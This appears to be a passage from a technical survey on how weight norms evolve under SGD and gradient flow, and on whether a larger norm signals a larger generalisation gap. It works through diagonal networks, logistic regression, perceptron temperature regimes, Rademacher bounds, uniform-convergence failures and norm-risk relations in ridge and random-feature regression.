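One SGD step multiplies the product uᵢvᵢ by (1 − zᵢ)(1 + zᵢ) = 1 − zᵢ². Gradient flow takes infinitely small steps, so the squares add up to nothing and the product stays constant. With finite steps, the sum of zᵢ² over one unit of time is about 4γ²λᵢR, so the product decays:

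uᵢvᵢ(t) = uᵢvᵢ(0) exp(−4γ²λᵢ ∫₀ᵗ R ds)

García Malaxechebarría and colleagues prove this identity for homogenised SGD with λᵢ = 1. The sign of zᵢ does not matter, so later noise cannot undo the decay.

The product determines how long the weights must be to give a particular prediction, because

(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)² = θᵢ² + 4(uᵢvᵢ)²

For a fixed θᵢ, a smaller product means a smaller norm. Suppose that every λᵢ and βᵢ is 1, that every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at 1, and that training reaches zero risk. The final norm then depends only on γ²∫R, the accumulated noise:

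| Accumulated noise γ²∫R | Final product uᵢvᵢ | Final average squared norm S | Stability limit on γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (gradient flow) | 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 1.92 | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| very large | 0 | 1 | 1 |

S starts at 2, so gradient flow increases the weight norm, while enough noise leaves it smaller than at the start. A smaller norm also allows larger stable steps.

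The immediate effect of noise is still to lengthen the weights, as in every model so far. For uncorrelated inputs of variance one, S obeys

dS/dt = −(2γ/d) Σᵢ eᵢθᵢ + 4γ²RS

The last term comes from noise and is never negative. But noise also scatters the effective weights around their targets, and the gradient then pulls them back. If every βᵢ is 1 and the errors average to zero, the first term equals −8γR, and the equation becomes

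dS/dt = −4γR(2 − γS)

The norm falls whenever γS is below 2. The model never regains the lost product, so its final norm is lower than under gradient flow. In least squares, by contrast, a model that fits its data ends with its gradient-flow norm.

### What the step-size experiments show

Near a zero-risk solution, the risk falls only if γS is below 1, while the norm falls if γS is below 2. When γS is between 1 and 2, the risk should therefore rise while the norm falls. The falling norm reduces γS, and if γS drops below 1 before the weights diverge, the risk can start to fall again. At the gradient-flow solution in the table, this range is about 0.45 < γ < 0.89. The calculation is local and does not prove that a run in this range will recover.

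García Malaxechebarría and colleagues saw this pattern when they varied the step size in the same setting, with d = 1,000 and 30 runs. The risk rose sharply while the trace of the Hessian fell markedly. They report that such increases in risk are often temporary and that training then converges. In a separate test on the related network with effective weights uᵢvᵢ, at γ = 0.1, the trace curves from different runs concentrated around a deterministic limit as d grew.

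Their convergence theorem covers only small step sizes. It shows that if every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at 1 and the inputs are uncorrelated, the risk of homogenised SGD decays exponentially to zero with high probability. Noise barely changes the norm at such step sizes, and shrinking it substantially takes much larger ones. Integrating the risk along gradient flow gives an accumulated noise of about 0.031γ, so even at γ = 0.04, the largest step size in their simulations of the theorem, the final S is less than half a percent below its gradient-flow value.

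In these experiments, a smaller norm does not mean a better predictor. The data are streaming and every input coordinate has positive variance, so θ = β is the only predictor with zero risk. Two runs that reach it with different step sizes can have very different norms and curvatures but make identical predictions. With a fixed training set and more weights than examples, many predictors can fit the labels, and the decay of the products could affect which one SGD finds. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues cite earlier work on sparse regression with these networks in which large step sizes improved SGD's solutions but worsened gradient descent's.

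## Why the norm keeps growing in classification

With squared loss, the labels fix how large the outputs should be, so weights that are too large cause errors. The logistic loss sets no such target. A training set is separable if some linear classifier labels every example correctly. Doubling that classifier's weights doubles every margin and lowers the logistic loss on every example, so no finite weight vector minimises the loss, and training keeps increasing the weight norm.

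### Logarithmic growth on separable data

Under gradient flow, the margin m of a single input of length 1 with label +1 grows at rate 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is close to e⁻ᵐ once m is large. Then m ≈ log t, where t is the total training time, so increasing the margin by 1 multiplies the total training time by about 2.7.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that full-batch gradient descent behaves this way on every separable data set if the step size is small enough. After t steps, the weights are

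w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

Here ŵ is the max-margin vector, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. For almost all data sets the remainder stays bounded, so the weights eventually point along ŵ. The examples closest to the decision boundary determine this direction. As the weights grow, the gradient from every other example becomes exponentially smaller than theirs, so the updates become combinations of the closest examples alone.

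The training loss falls as 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps. A classifier can therefore keep improving long after its training loss is negligible. Its test loss may rise at the same time, because the logistic loss on a misclassified input grows in proportion to the norm.

Soudry and colleagues saw this pattern in a convolutional network that they trained with SGD and momentum on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs:

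| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The norm rises by about 7 for each tenfold increase in epochs, both before and after epoch 400, which is consistent with logarithmic growth. Soudry and colleagues argue that the validation loss rises because the weight norm is larger, not because the model is worse. That is fair for the predicted classes, but the network also assigns higher probabilities to its remaining wrong predictions, which matters to anyone who uses those probabilities.

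### Noisy labels

Suppose instead that labels are random, and an input x has label +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−⟨w*, x⟩)) for some finite w*. The risk is then lowest at w*. A longer vector in the same direction gives the same predicted classes, but with probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

The norm can diverge in training even when the risk is minimized at a finite norm. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study Gaussian inputs that vary in at least as many directions as there are training examples. A linear classifier can then fit any labels, including wrong ones, so the training set is separable and the norm diverges. The classifier's predictions disagree with a constant fraction of labels on new examples, and the loss on each of these grows in proportion to the norm, so the logistic risk goes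 to infinity.

Stopping at a suitable time avoids this, and the excess risk then vanishes as the training set grows. The stopping time in the theorem depends on the unknown w*, so it can serve only as a benchmark. Early stopping again acts much like a ridge penalty. After t steps of size η, the norm is between 0.585 and 3.415 times the norm of the ridge solution with penalty 1/(ηt).

Shortening the weight vector after training would not fully correct the classifier, because the vector's direction can be poor too. Wu and colleagues prove that, in one class of these problems, every classifier that fits all n training labels has an excess error rate of at least order 1/√(log n). Such classifiers therefore need exponentially many examples to reach a small excess error rate, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many.

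Streaming SGD has no fixed training set to separate, so its norm depends on whether the classes themselves overlap. For two equally likely Gaussian clusters with identity covariance and centres μ and −μ, the risk is lowest at w = 2μ. *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) finds that the norm stays bounded for identity covariance. It also considers a model in which the input variances and the cluster centre's coordinates both follow power laws. In the extreme version of this model, the risk falls to zero and the norm grows logarithmically.

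The logistic risk is convex, which limits how fast the norm can grow in such problems. Under gradient flow, the length of the gradient never increases, so the weights never move faster than at the start. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) uses this to show that the largest class weight norm grows at most linearly in time. Noise of size σ therefore leaves the dynamics close to the noiseless case up to a time of order 1/σ.

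### A perceptron with examples near the boundary

Labels can also be noise-free while new inputs fall arbitrarily close to the true boundary. Every finite training set is then separable, but its margin shrinks as more examples arrive. Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, worked out how the norm grows in this case for a perceptron, a linear classifier, trained on labels from another linear classifier, the teacher.

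The label is the sign of the first input coordinate, x₁, so the teacher's weights point along the first axis. The density of x₁ is proportional to

|x₁|^χ exp(−x₁²/2)

and the other d − 1 coordinates are standard Gaussian. The parameter χ controls how many examples lie near the boundary. The probability that |x₁| is below a small distance δ is proportional to δ^(1+χ), so a larger χ means fewer close examples and an easier problem. Setting χ = 0 gives ordinary Gaussian inputs.

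The perceptron's output is ⟨w, x⟩/√d, and training minimises the hinge loss max(0, κ − y⟨w, x⟩/√d), where κ is the required margin. An example is fitted when its loss is zero, and it then has no effect on the updates. Training starts from w = 0 and ends when all P training examples are fitted.

The temperature is T = η/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. Here, time t is the number of steps multiplied by η. Dividing the output by √d has the same effect as dividing the step size by d, so when B = 1, T is the scaled step size γ of the earlier sections.

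### The aligned and orthogonal weights

Let w₁ be the weight along the teacher and w⊥ the vector of all the other weights. Only w₁ helps predict the label. The ratio q = w₁/‖w⊥‖ determines the angle between the two classifiers, which is about 1/q radians when q is large.

When T is much larger than κ, an example remains unfitted only if the random contribution from w⊥ outweighs w₁|x₁|. Such examples lie within a distance of about 1/q from the boundary, so they make up a fraction c₂q^(−(χ+1)) of the data. For large d and q, the weights obey

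dw₁/dt = (c₁/√d) q^(−(χ+2))

d‖w⊥‖/dt = q^(−(χ+1)) [c₂T/(2‖w⊥‖) − 1/√(2πd)]

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend only on χ. At χ = 1 they are about 0.27 and 0.25.

The aligned weight always grows, but more and more slowly, because fewer examples remain unfitted and those that do have small x₁. In the second equation, the positive term comes from sampling noise, which adds squared length to w⊥ just as it does in regression. The negative term is the gradient, which shrinks w⊥. Both are proportional to the fraction of unfitted examples, so the point at which they balance does not depend on how far training has progressed:

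‖w⊥‖ = c₂√(π/2) · T√d

The orthogonal part therefore settles at a length proportional to temperature. With ‖w⊥‖ constant, the first equation says that w₁ grows at a rate proportional to w₁^(−(χ+2)), and integrating gives

w₁ ∝ T√d · (t/(Td))^(1/(3+χ))

The combination t/(Td) equals the number of examples processed, counting repeats, divided by d. The angle therefore depends on how many examples SGD has processed, and T only scales the weights. This is because, if κ is negligible and training starts from zero, doubling η doubles the weight vector at every step without changing which examples are fitted.

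For χ = 1, the equations give approximately:

| Examples processed per weight | Angle to teacher | Test error | Norm/√d at T = 1 | Norm/√d at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13° | 1.4% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.2° | 0.14% | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3° | 0.014% | 13.5 | 26.9 |

The exponent 1/(3+χ) comes from the density of examples near the boundary and does not require sampling noise. Under gradient flow on the logistic risk, with the same inputs and only w₁ to learn, the gradient comes mainly from examples within about 1/w₁ of the boundary. Their share of the data is proportional to w₁^(−(χ+1)), and their typical x₁ is about 1/w₁, so w₁ again grows at a rate proportional to w₁^(−(χ+2)).

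At χ = 0, the exponent is 1/3. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same exponent from gradient flow in a model with many classes, where a student learns a teacher's sharply peaked class probabilities. The scale of the student's weights should grow as t^(1/3) while its loss falls as t^(−1/3). In simulations, the weight scale grew with an exponent of 0.38. With weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, the loss could still fall as t^(−1/3) while the weight scale barely grew. The student then improved by rotating its weights toward the teacher's.

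### Where the streaming equations fail

The perceptron equations average over an unlimited supply of data, but SGD draws from P stored examples. Sclocchi and Wyart estimate when the difference starts to matter. Let φ be the fraction of examples not yet fitted. The average gradient has length of order φ/√d, and the error from having only P examples has length of order √(φ/P). The average is much larger as long as

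φ ≫ d/P

The equations therefore fail once only about d examples remain unfitted. Around this time the training and test errors separate. Since φ is proportional to q^(−(χ+1)), this happens when q is of order (P/d)^(1/(1+χ)). Multiplying by ‖w⊥‖, which is of order T√d, gives the norm at that time:

‖w‖ ∼ T√d · (P/d)^(1/(1+χ))

For fixed d, this is T·P^(1/(1+χ)). The corresponding time is proportional to T·P^b, with b = 1 + 2/(1+χ). At χ = 1, the equations hold for a number of passes through the data proportional to P/d, so they can remain accurate long after SGD starts reusing examples.

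This argument is heuristic. In simulations with d = 128, the norm at the end of training followed the same powers of T and P as the norm at the breakdown. Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, obtain the final exponent from a different argument. Among P examples, the one closest to the boundary is typically at a distance of order P^(−1/(1+χ)). Fitting it requires q to be of order P^(1/(1+χ)), and the noise has already made ‖w⊥‖ proportional to T.

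At χ = 1, the final norm is proportional to T√P. A training set with 100 times as many examples gives a norm 10 times as large. With Gaussian inputs (χ = 0), it would be 100 times as large.

### The same norm at two temperatures

In the noise-dominated perceptron, the test error is of order 1/P for fixed d, whatever the temperature. At χ = 1, two changes that have the same effect on the final norm therefore have different effects on the classifier:

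| Change | Final norm | Angle to teacher | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the temperature | doubles | unchanged | unchanged |
| Use four times as many examples | doubles | halves | falls to a quarter |

At a fixed temperature T, a larger norm goes with a lower test error, both during a run and across training sets of different sizes. Norms at different temperatures are comparable only after each is divided by T. Because ‖w⊥‖ is proportional to T, ‖w‖/T measures the angle.

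In the perceptron, weight decay stops the growth of w₁ early without changing ‖w⊥‖. If the decay is strong enough to act before SGD has fitted the data, then at χ = 1, multiplying T by 16 multiplies w₁ by 8 and ‖w⊥‖ by 16. The norm grows, but the angle doubles and the test error quadruples. The ratio ‖w‖/T halves, correctly indicating a worse classifier.

The rule also depends on clean labels. With noisy labels, as in the logistic problem above, test error can rise while the norm grows at a fixed temperature.

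### Large batches and low temperatures

The temperature T controls the final norm only when batches are small and T is large compared with the margin κ. If T is much smaller than κ, the weights grow mainly because they must reach the margin, and SGD behaves like gradient descent.

Large batches break the rule differently. At a fixed temperature, a larger batch means a larger learning rate, and the first step alone gives w₁ a size of order η. This exceeds the noise-dominated value, (η/B)P^(1/(1+χ)), once B is above a critical batch size

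B* ∼ P^(1/(1+χ))

Sclocchi and Wyart therefore distinguish three regimes, given here for fixed d:

| Regime | Conditions | Final norm is of order |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-dominated | B ≪ B*, T ≫ κ | T·P^(1/(1+χ)) |
| First-step-dominated | B ≫ B*, η ≫ κP^(1/(1+χ)) | η |
| Gradient descent | T ≪ κ, η ≪ κP^(1/(1+χ)) | κP^(1/(1+χ)) |

After a large first step, q is proportional to √B while ‖w‖/T is proportional to B, so the ratio no longer measures the angle in the same way. The classifier can still be good. In simulations with χ = 1, using the full training set as one batch with a large learning rate gave the lowest test error and fitted nearly every example in a single step.

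Momentum again acts like a rescaled learning rate, so it doesn't change the three regimes. With a momentum parameter of 0.9 and small batches, the final ‖w⊥‖ is 10 times as large as without momentum.

### Tests on image classifiers

Sclocchi and Wyart looked for the same regimes in deep networks. They trained a fully connected network to separate even from odd handwritten MNIST digits, and a convolutional network to separate animals from other objects in CIFAR-10. These networks have no single aligned weight, so they measured the average product of label and output on test images. With a very small margin, both networks showed all three regimes.

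The critical batch size grew roughly as P^0.2 on MNIST and P^0.4 on CIFAR-10. If the perceptron formula applies, these exponents imply χ ≈ 4 and χ ≈ 1.5, compared with earlier estimates of 6 and 1.5 from kernel regression. But with a margin of 1, the MNIST exponent was 0.4 instead of 0.2, so the exponent depends on the training set-up as well as the data.

Sclocchi and colleagues measured how far the weights move from their starting point, relative to their initial norm. They fitted this change as a power of T times a power of P in two settings, lazy training and feature learning. In lazy training, small weight changes are enough to fit the data, and the network is almost linear in its weights. In feature learning, the weights change enough to alter the network's internal representation of the data.

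| Network and data | Lazy: power of T | Lazy: power of P | Feature learning: power of T | Feature learning: power of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The fitted exponents have an uncertainty of about 0.2. The exponent of T is close to the perceptron's value of 1 in lazy training but clearly lower in feature learning. For CIFAR-10, χ = 1.5 predicts an exponent of 0.4 for P, which is consistent with the fits. For MNIST, the kernel estimate χ = 6 predicts only 0.14, well below the fitted 0.4. On the fully connected MNIST network, cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to any number of classes) with early stopping gave the same exponents as hinge loss.

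Test error did not follow the perceptron's pattern, because changing the temperature also changed what the networks learned. For lazy convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with enough training data, raising the temperature first increased the test error and then reduced it. With larger training sets, the error began to fall at a lower temperature, but at about the same relative weight change. Sclocchi and colleagues interpret that point as the end of lazy training. They leave open what determines whether noise helps or hurts.

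The benefit of noise also varied between networks in the later experiments with a margin of 1. On MNIST, the fully connected network did best in the noise-dominated regime, even when every run used early stopping. On CIFAR-10, early stopping let gradient descent match noise-dominated SGD, so good performance there did not require the extra weight growth from noise.

These 2023 experiments used small networks and two-class image tasks. Later work on language models tests parts of the theory, but not its formula for the norm. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) changed the learning rate or batch size partway through training a model with 111 million parameters. A measure of gradient noise relative to the gradient responded to the learning rate as the temperature picture predicts, but not to the batch size. The ratio η/B may therefore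 be too simple a summary of noise in such models.

The prediction that the critical batch size grows with the amount of data has more support. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) finds that it increases with data size and hardly changes with model size. However, the paper defines it differently, as the batch size that gives the fastest training without raising the final risk. Its theory also assumes least squares with power-law data, where the exponent is between 0 and ½ when noise dominates the error. The result therefore does not confirm the perceptron's explanation, which is based on examples near the boundary.

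## Does a larger norm mean a larger generalisation gap?

In the noise-dominated perceptron, test error falls as the weight norm grows at a fixed temperature. In logistic regression with noisy labels and more weights than examples, the norm and the risk go to infinity together. Statistical learning theory offers a general reason to expect the norm and the generalisation gap to grow together:

1. Predictors whose norm stays below a fixed limit form a restricted class, which cannot fit arbitrary labels.
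2. If a class is restricted enough, every predictor in it has a small generalisation gap.
3. Training finds predictors of small norm.
4. A growing norm is therefore a sign of a growing gap.

For linear predictors, a theorem shows that a small norm implies a small generalisation gap. It doesn't follow that the gap grows with the norm, because the theorem gives only an upper bound, which can rise while the gap stays the same or falls. In streaming SGD, for example, the gap is zero however large the norm becomes. Arguing from the norm to the gap can be informative only when SGD reuses stored examples and the bound is reasonably close to the true gap.

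### Rademacher complexity and the linear bound

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of predictors can fit random labels. Give each of the n training inputs a random sign zᵢ, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and look for the predictor whose outputs agree best with the signs. For linear predictors with norm at most M, the complexity is the average, over inputs and signs, of

max over ‖w‖ ≤ M of (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩

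The sum equals ⟨w, Σᵢzᵢxᵢ⟩, which is largest when w has length M and points along Σᵢzᵢxᵢ. The complexity is therefore M/n times the average length of that vector. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms average to zero, and the average squared length is n𝔼‖x‖². An average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, so

complexity ≤ M √(𝔼‖x‖²) / √n

This is the norm times the input length, divided by √n.

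To relate the complexity to the generalisation gap, we compare the training set with a second sample of n fresh examples. Swapping a training example with its counterpart in the second sample leaves all the probabilities unchanged but flips the sign of that pair's contribution to the difference in loss, which is where the random signs come from. If the loss changes by at most L when the output changes by 1, the largest gap in the class is on average at most 2L times the complexity.

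For logistic loss, L = 1. With 100 independent inputs of variance one, 10,000 examples and M = 2, the average of the largest gap is at most 0.4. Doubling M doubles this bound, and quadrupling the number of examples halves it. This is called a uniform convergence bound because it covers every predictor in the class at once.

The corresponding bound on a classifier's error rate depends on the norm divided by the margin. Doubling the weights doubles both, so the bound does not change. When logistic loss makes the weights grow forever on separable data, the ratio of the norm to the smallest margin approaches its minimum. This kind of growth is no reason to expect more classification errors, even if the capacity argument is correct.

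### Norms that grow with the training set

For the bound to shrink as the training set grows, the norm has to grow more slowly than √n at a fixed margin. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether this holds in deep networks in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST digits, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. To make runs on different numbers of images comparable, they stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its training images with a margin of at least 10.

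Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). Over the same range, the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms (the largest factor by which each layer can lengthen a vector) grew roughly in proportion to n. Two published bounds for deep networks multiply this product by a measure of distance from initialisation and divide by the margin times √n. Both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, so they predicted worse generalisation with more data.

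The result depends on the settings. The fitted exponents imply these changes for a tenfold increase in training data:

| Network and batch size | Change in bounds | Change in test error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, batch size 1 | × 4.8 | × 0.37 |
| Depth 5, batch size 32 | × 0.59 | × 0.36 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | × 0.86 | × 0.45 |

With larger batches or a shallower network, the bounds fall, but much more slowly than the test error. The distance from initialisation still grew roughly as n^0.35 with squared loss, so the growth of the norms is not specific to cross-entropy loss, which has no finite minimiser on separable data.

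Sampling noise probably accounts for part of the growth. With n fixed at 16,384, smaller batches raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude but slightly lowered the test error. Two runs that used the same images in different orders also ended up far apart, and the distance between them grew with n about as fast as the distance from initialisation.

In the perceptron studied by Sclocchi and Wyart, the norm can grow so fast that the bounds do not shrink with n, even with clean labels. In the noise-dominated regime, the final norm grows as √n when relatively few examples lie near the boundary (χ = 1), so the linear bound does not fall. With Gaussian inputs, the norm grows as n, so the bound rises as √n. Test error falls as 1/n in both cases because only a tiny share of the examples require a large norm.

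### Label noise and kernel norms

Noisy labels can increase the norm much more sharply. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, studied kernel machines, which are linear predictors on a large, often infinite, set of fixed features of the input. The norm here is the length of the weight vector. A Gaussian kernel's features are smooth, so a predictor needs a very large norm to give one mislabelled example a different output from its neighbours.

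Belkin and colleagues prove that if the labels contain noise, any Gaussian-kernel predictor that fits all n of them, with a fixed margin on at least a fixed share, very probably has norm at least

A exp(B n^(1/d))

where A and B are positive constants and d is the input dimension. This eventually exceeds every power of n, while most bounds for kernel methods grow as some power of the norm, so those bounds go to infinity. In high dimension, however, the exponent grows slowly. At d = 50, a thousandfold increase in n raises n^(1/d) by only 15%, so the theorem alone says little about data sets of ordinary size.

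The experiments are more persuasive. On a synthetic problem with 50 inputs and two well-separated classes, adding 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, but the test error rose only to about 1%, which is close to the best possible. The generalisation gap grew by about one percentage point, because the classifier fits its noisy training labels but cannot predict the noise in the test labels. One could not have predicted the size of this increase from the norm.

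When the two classes already overlapped, so that even the best classifier misclassified 15.9% of examples, extra label noise hardly changed the norm. The same contrast appeared in real data. A little label noise greatly increased the norm on MNIST, where the labels are almost always clear, but even 10% label noise barely changed it on TIMIT, a speech data set with ambiguous labels.

*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) concludes that a kernel's structure matters, because a successful interpolator must preserve the signal while limiting the damage from the noise it fits. The norm combines the weights that preserve the signal with those that limit the damage, without distinguishing between them.

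### When a class of good predictors has a bad bound

One response to these results is to look for a smaller class than all predictors below some norm. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that this can fail even when the class contains only predictors that training produces, all with tiny test error.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input with label y has a few signal coordinates, equal to 2yu for a fixed vector u of length 1/√n, and D noise coordinates with total variance 32, where D is much larger than n. Starting from zero weights, the algorithm adds y times the input for each training example. The signal weights end at 2nu, and the noise weights end at the sum of all the noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

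On a fresh input, the signal contributes 4 to the margin. The noise weights contribute a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 when D = 1,000n, so errors are very rare. The noise weights contain each training input's own noise vector, which adds about 32 to that input's margin and brings it to about 36.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels, the margins become about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet this reversed data set was exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

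A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of unlucky data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every predictor. If the excluded data sets have total probability at most 1/4, then some data set and its reversed copy are both still included, and the bound must hold on both for the classifier trained on the original. That classifier has test error near 0 but an error of 1 on the reversed copy. The bound must be at least as large as this difference, so it is close to 1 and therefore useless.

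The squared norm in this example is about 36n, and the noise weights account for 32n of it, so eight-ninths of the squared norm has almost no effect on fresh predictions. The norm grows as √n, so the linear bound stays constant however much data there is.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden ReLU units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5). But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

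The proof rules out two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and test error in both directions, but not one-sided bounds, which limit only how far test error exceeds training error. This is because the classifier does worse on the reversed data than on fresh data, which is the opposite of overfitting. Nagarajan and Kolter argue, however, that existing techniques are in effect two-sided. They leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

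### Bounds for predictors that fit every label

Considering only predictors with zero training loss also avoids the problem. This excludes the classifier learned from the original data when we consider the reversed data, because it does not fit them.

*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) tests this idea on linear regression with a few signal inputs and a very large number of junk inputs, which are unrelated to the label and have total variance v. The paper omits the factor ½ from the squared loss, so the best possible risk is the label-noise variance σ². The rest of this section uses the same convention.

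When SGD starts from zero, it finds the interpolator with the smallest norm, which fits the label noise almost entirely through the junk inputs. The fitted noise is spread over many junk weights, so it has almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. If n grows faster than v, the risk approaches σ², even though the squared norm grows roughly as σ²n/v.

A norm limit explains this success only when combined with interpolation. Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest gap between training loss and risk, among all predictors no longer than the shortest interpolator, goes to infinity. An interpolator can also have a huge risk if its norm is huge. But among interpolators at most α times as long as the shortest one, the worst risk approaches α²σ². An interpolator 10% longer than the shortest therefore has a risk at most 21% above the noise level in this limit.

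Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extend the result to Gaussian inputs with any covariance. With high probability, every interpolator with norm at most M, where M is at least ‖β‖, satisfies

risk ≤ (1 + small correction) × M² 𝔼‖x‖² / n

Apart from the correction, the right-hand side is the square of the linear complexity bound. The precise constant is essential because, with noisy labels, the risk of an interpolator cannot fall below σ², so a bound that was too large by a factor of two could never show that the risk approaches σ².

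If the inputs have enough weak directions, the shortest interpolator has norm at most about ‖β‖ + σ√(n/v), where v is now the total variance of the weak directions. A sharper version of the bound also replaces 𝔼‖x‖² with v when there are only a few strong directions. For ‖β‖ = σ = 1 and v = 10, ignoring the small corrections, the two formulas give:

| Examples n | Limit on the norm | Limit on the risk |
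|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 1.21 |
| 100,000 | 101 | 1.02 |

The training loss is zero, so the limit on the risk is also the limit on the generalisation gap. The norm limit grows ninefold while the gap limit falls toward its minimum of 1. Norm-based capacity can therefore explain good generalisation here, but only if the norm is measured relative to √n.

For a fixed training set, the bound rises with the square of the norm, but it describes the worst interpolator with a given norm. The interpolator with the lowest risk usually has a larger norm than the minimum-norm interpolator, because finding it requires knowing the covariance of the inputs as well as fitting the labels.

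Bartlett and Long showed that no tight bound on the excess risk can depend only on the learned predictor and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues reply that this result rules out only bounds that cannot use the fact that the training loss is zero. Their proof requires Gaussian inputs, though they expect similar bounds to hold more widely. The proof also does not cover deep networks or predictors with small but non-zero training loss, such as those produced by early stopping.

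### The exact relation between norm and risk

Bounds show how bad a predictor of a given norm could be. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate the actual relationship between the fitted predictor's norm and its risk in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*. In large problems, both quantities concentrate around deterministic values, as the learning curves of SGD do. The calculation concerns the end of training, so it compares different fitted models rather than moments in one run.

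For linear regression with uncorrelated inputs of variance one, let N be the squared norm of the least-squares solution, or of the shortest interpolator if there are several solutions. With more examples than weights, the excess risk is

N − ‖β‖²

With fewer examples than weights, it is

√((N − ‖β‖² + σ²)² + 4‖β‖²σ²) − σ²

In the first formula, risk rises in a straight line with the squared norm. The second formula gives a U-shaped curve, with its minimum at N = ‖β‖² − σ². For d = 500, ‖β‖² = 10 and σ² = 1, changing the number of examples gives:

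| Examples n | Squared norm | Excess risk | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| 250 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 400 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 450 | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| 750 | 12 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 5,500 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The models trained on 400 and 750 examples have the same norm, but the gap is more than twice as large for the model trained on 400. The model trained on 50 examples has the smallest norm in the table, yet its gap is large. Its risk is high because it has learned almost nothing, and all of that risk counts as gap because its training loss is zero.

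Regularisation can reverse the relation. With the best ridge penalty, dσ²/‖β‖², the excess risk is exactly ‖β‖² − N, so any increase in N comes with an equal decrease in risk. This happens because the penalty keeps out noise that would raise the risk on balance.

Wang and colleagues also study random-feature regression, which passes the inputs through p fixed random units and trains only the output weights. They keep the training set of n examples fixed and vary p. The risk rises to a peak as p approaches n and falls again beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. The norm also peaks near p = n, so a plot of risk against norm follows one curve as the norm rises and another as it falls.

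In random-feature regression, the curve of risk against norm is U-shaped when there are fewer units (p) than examples (n). At first, adding units raises the norm and lowers the risk because the model learns more of the signal. As p approaches n, both rise because the model fits more noise. Once p exceeds n, the risk is a linear function of the squared norm, and adding units lowers both. If the features' eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent 1.5, quadrupling the number of examples divides the line's slope by about eight.

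Two random-feature models on opposite sides of p = n can have the same norm, and Wang and colleagues find that the one with more units than examples has the lower risk. Their proof uses power-law approximations near the peak, but the experiments show the same ordering more widely.

Risk can also either rise or fall with the norm when the training set and model grow together. Wang and colleagues write the risk as a power of n times a power of the squared norm. For targets that would require infinite norm to learn completely, the exponent of the squared norm is positive in four of the five regimes they identify and negative in the fifth, where the number of units grows slowly and limits what the model can learn. In that regime, the norm grows because the model is learning, as it does along the power-law training path in least squares.

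### Other norms, and bias without a norm

Wang and colleagues compared several measures of capacity in two-layer networks trained on 4,000 MNIST images, some with wrong labels. The Euclidean norm of all the weights kept rising as they widened the network, even after the test loss had peaked and begun to fall, so it was no better a guide to the test loss than the number of parameters. They do not claim that the Euclidean norm is the best measure of capacity.

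The path norm did better. It is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is set to 1. This norm rose and then fell as the network widened, and its relation to test loss looked like the one in random-feature regression. Unlike the Euclidean norm, it also stays the same when ReLU units are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged.

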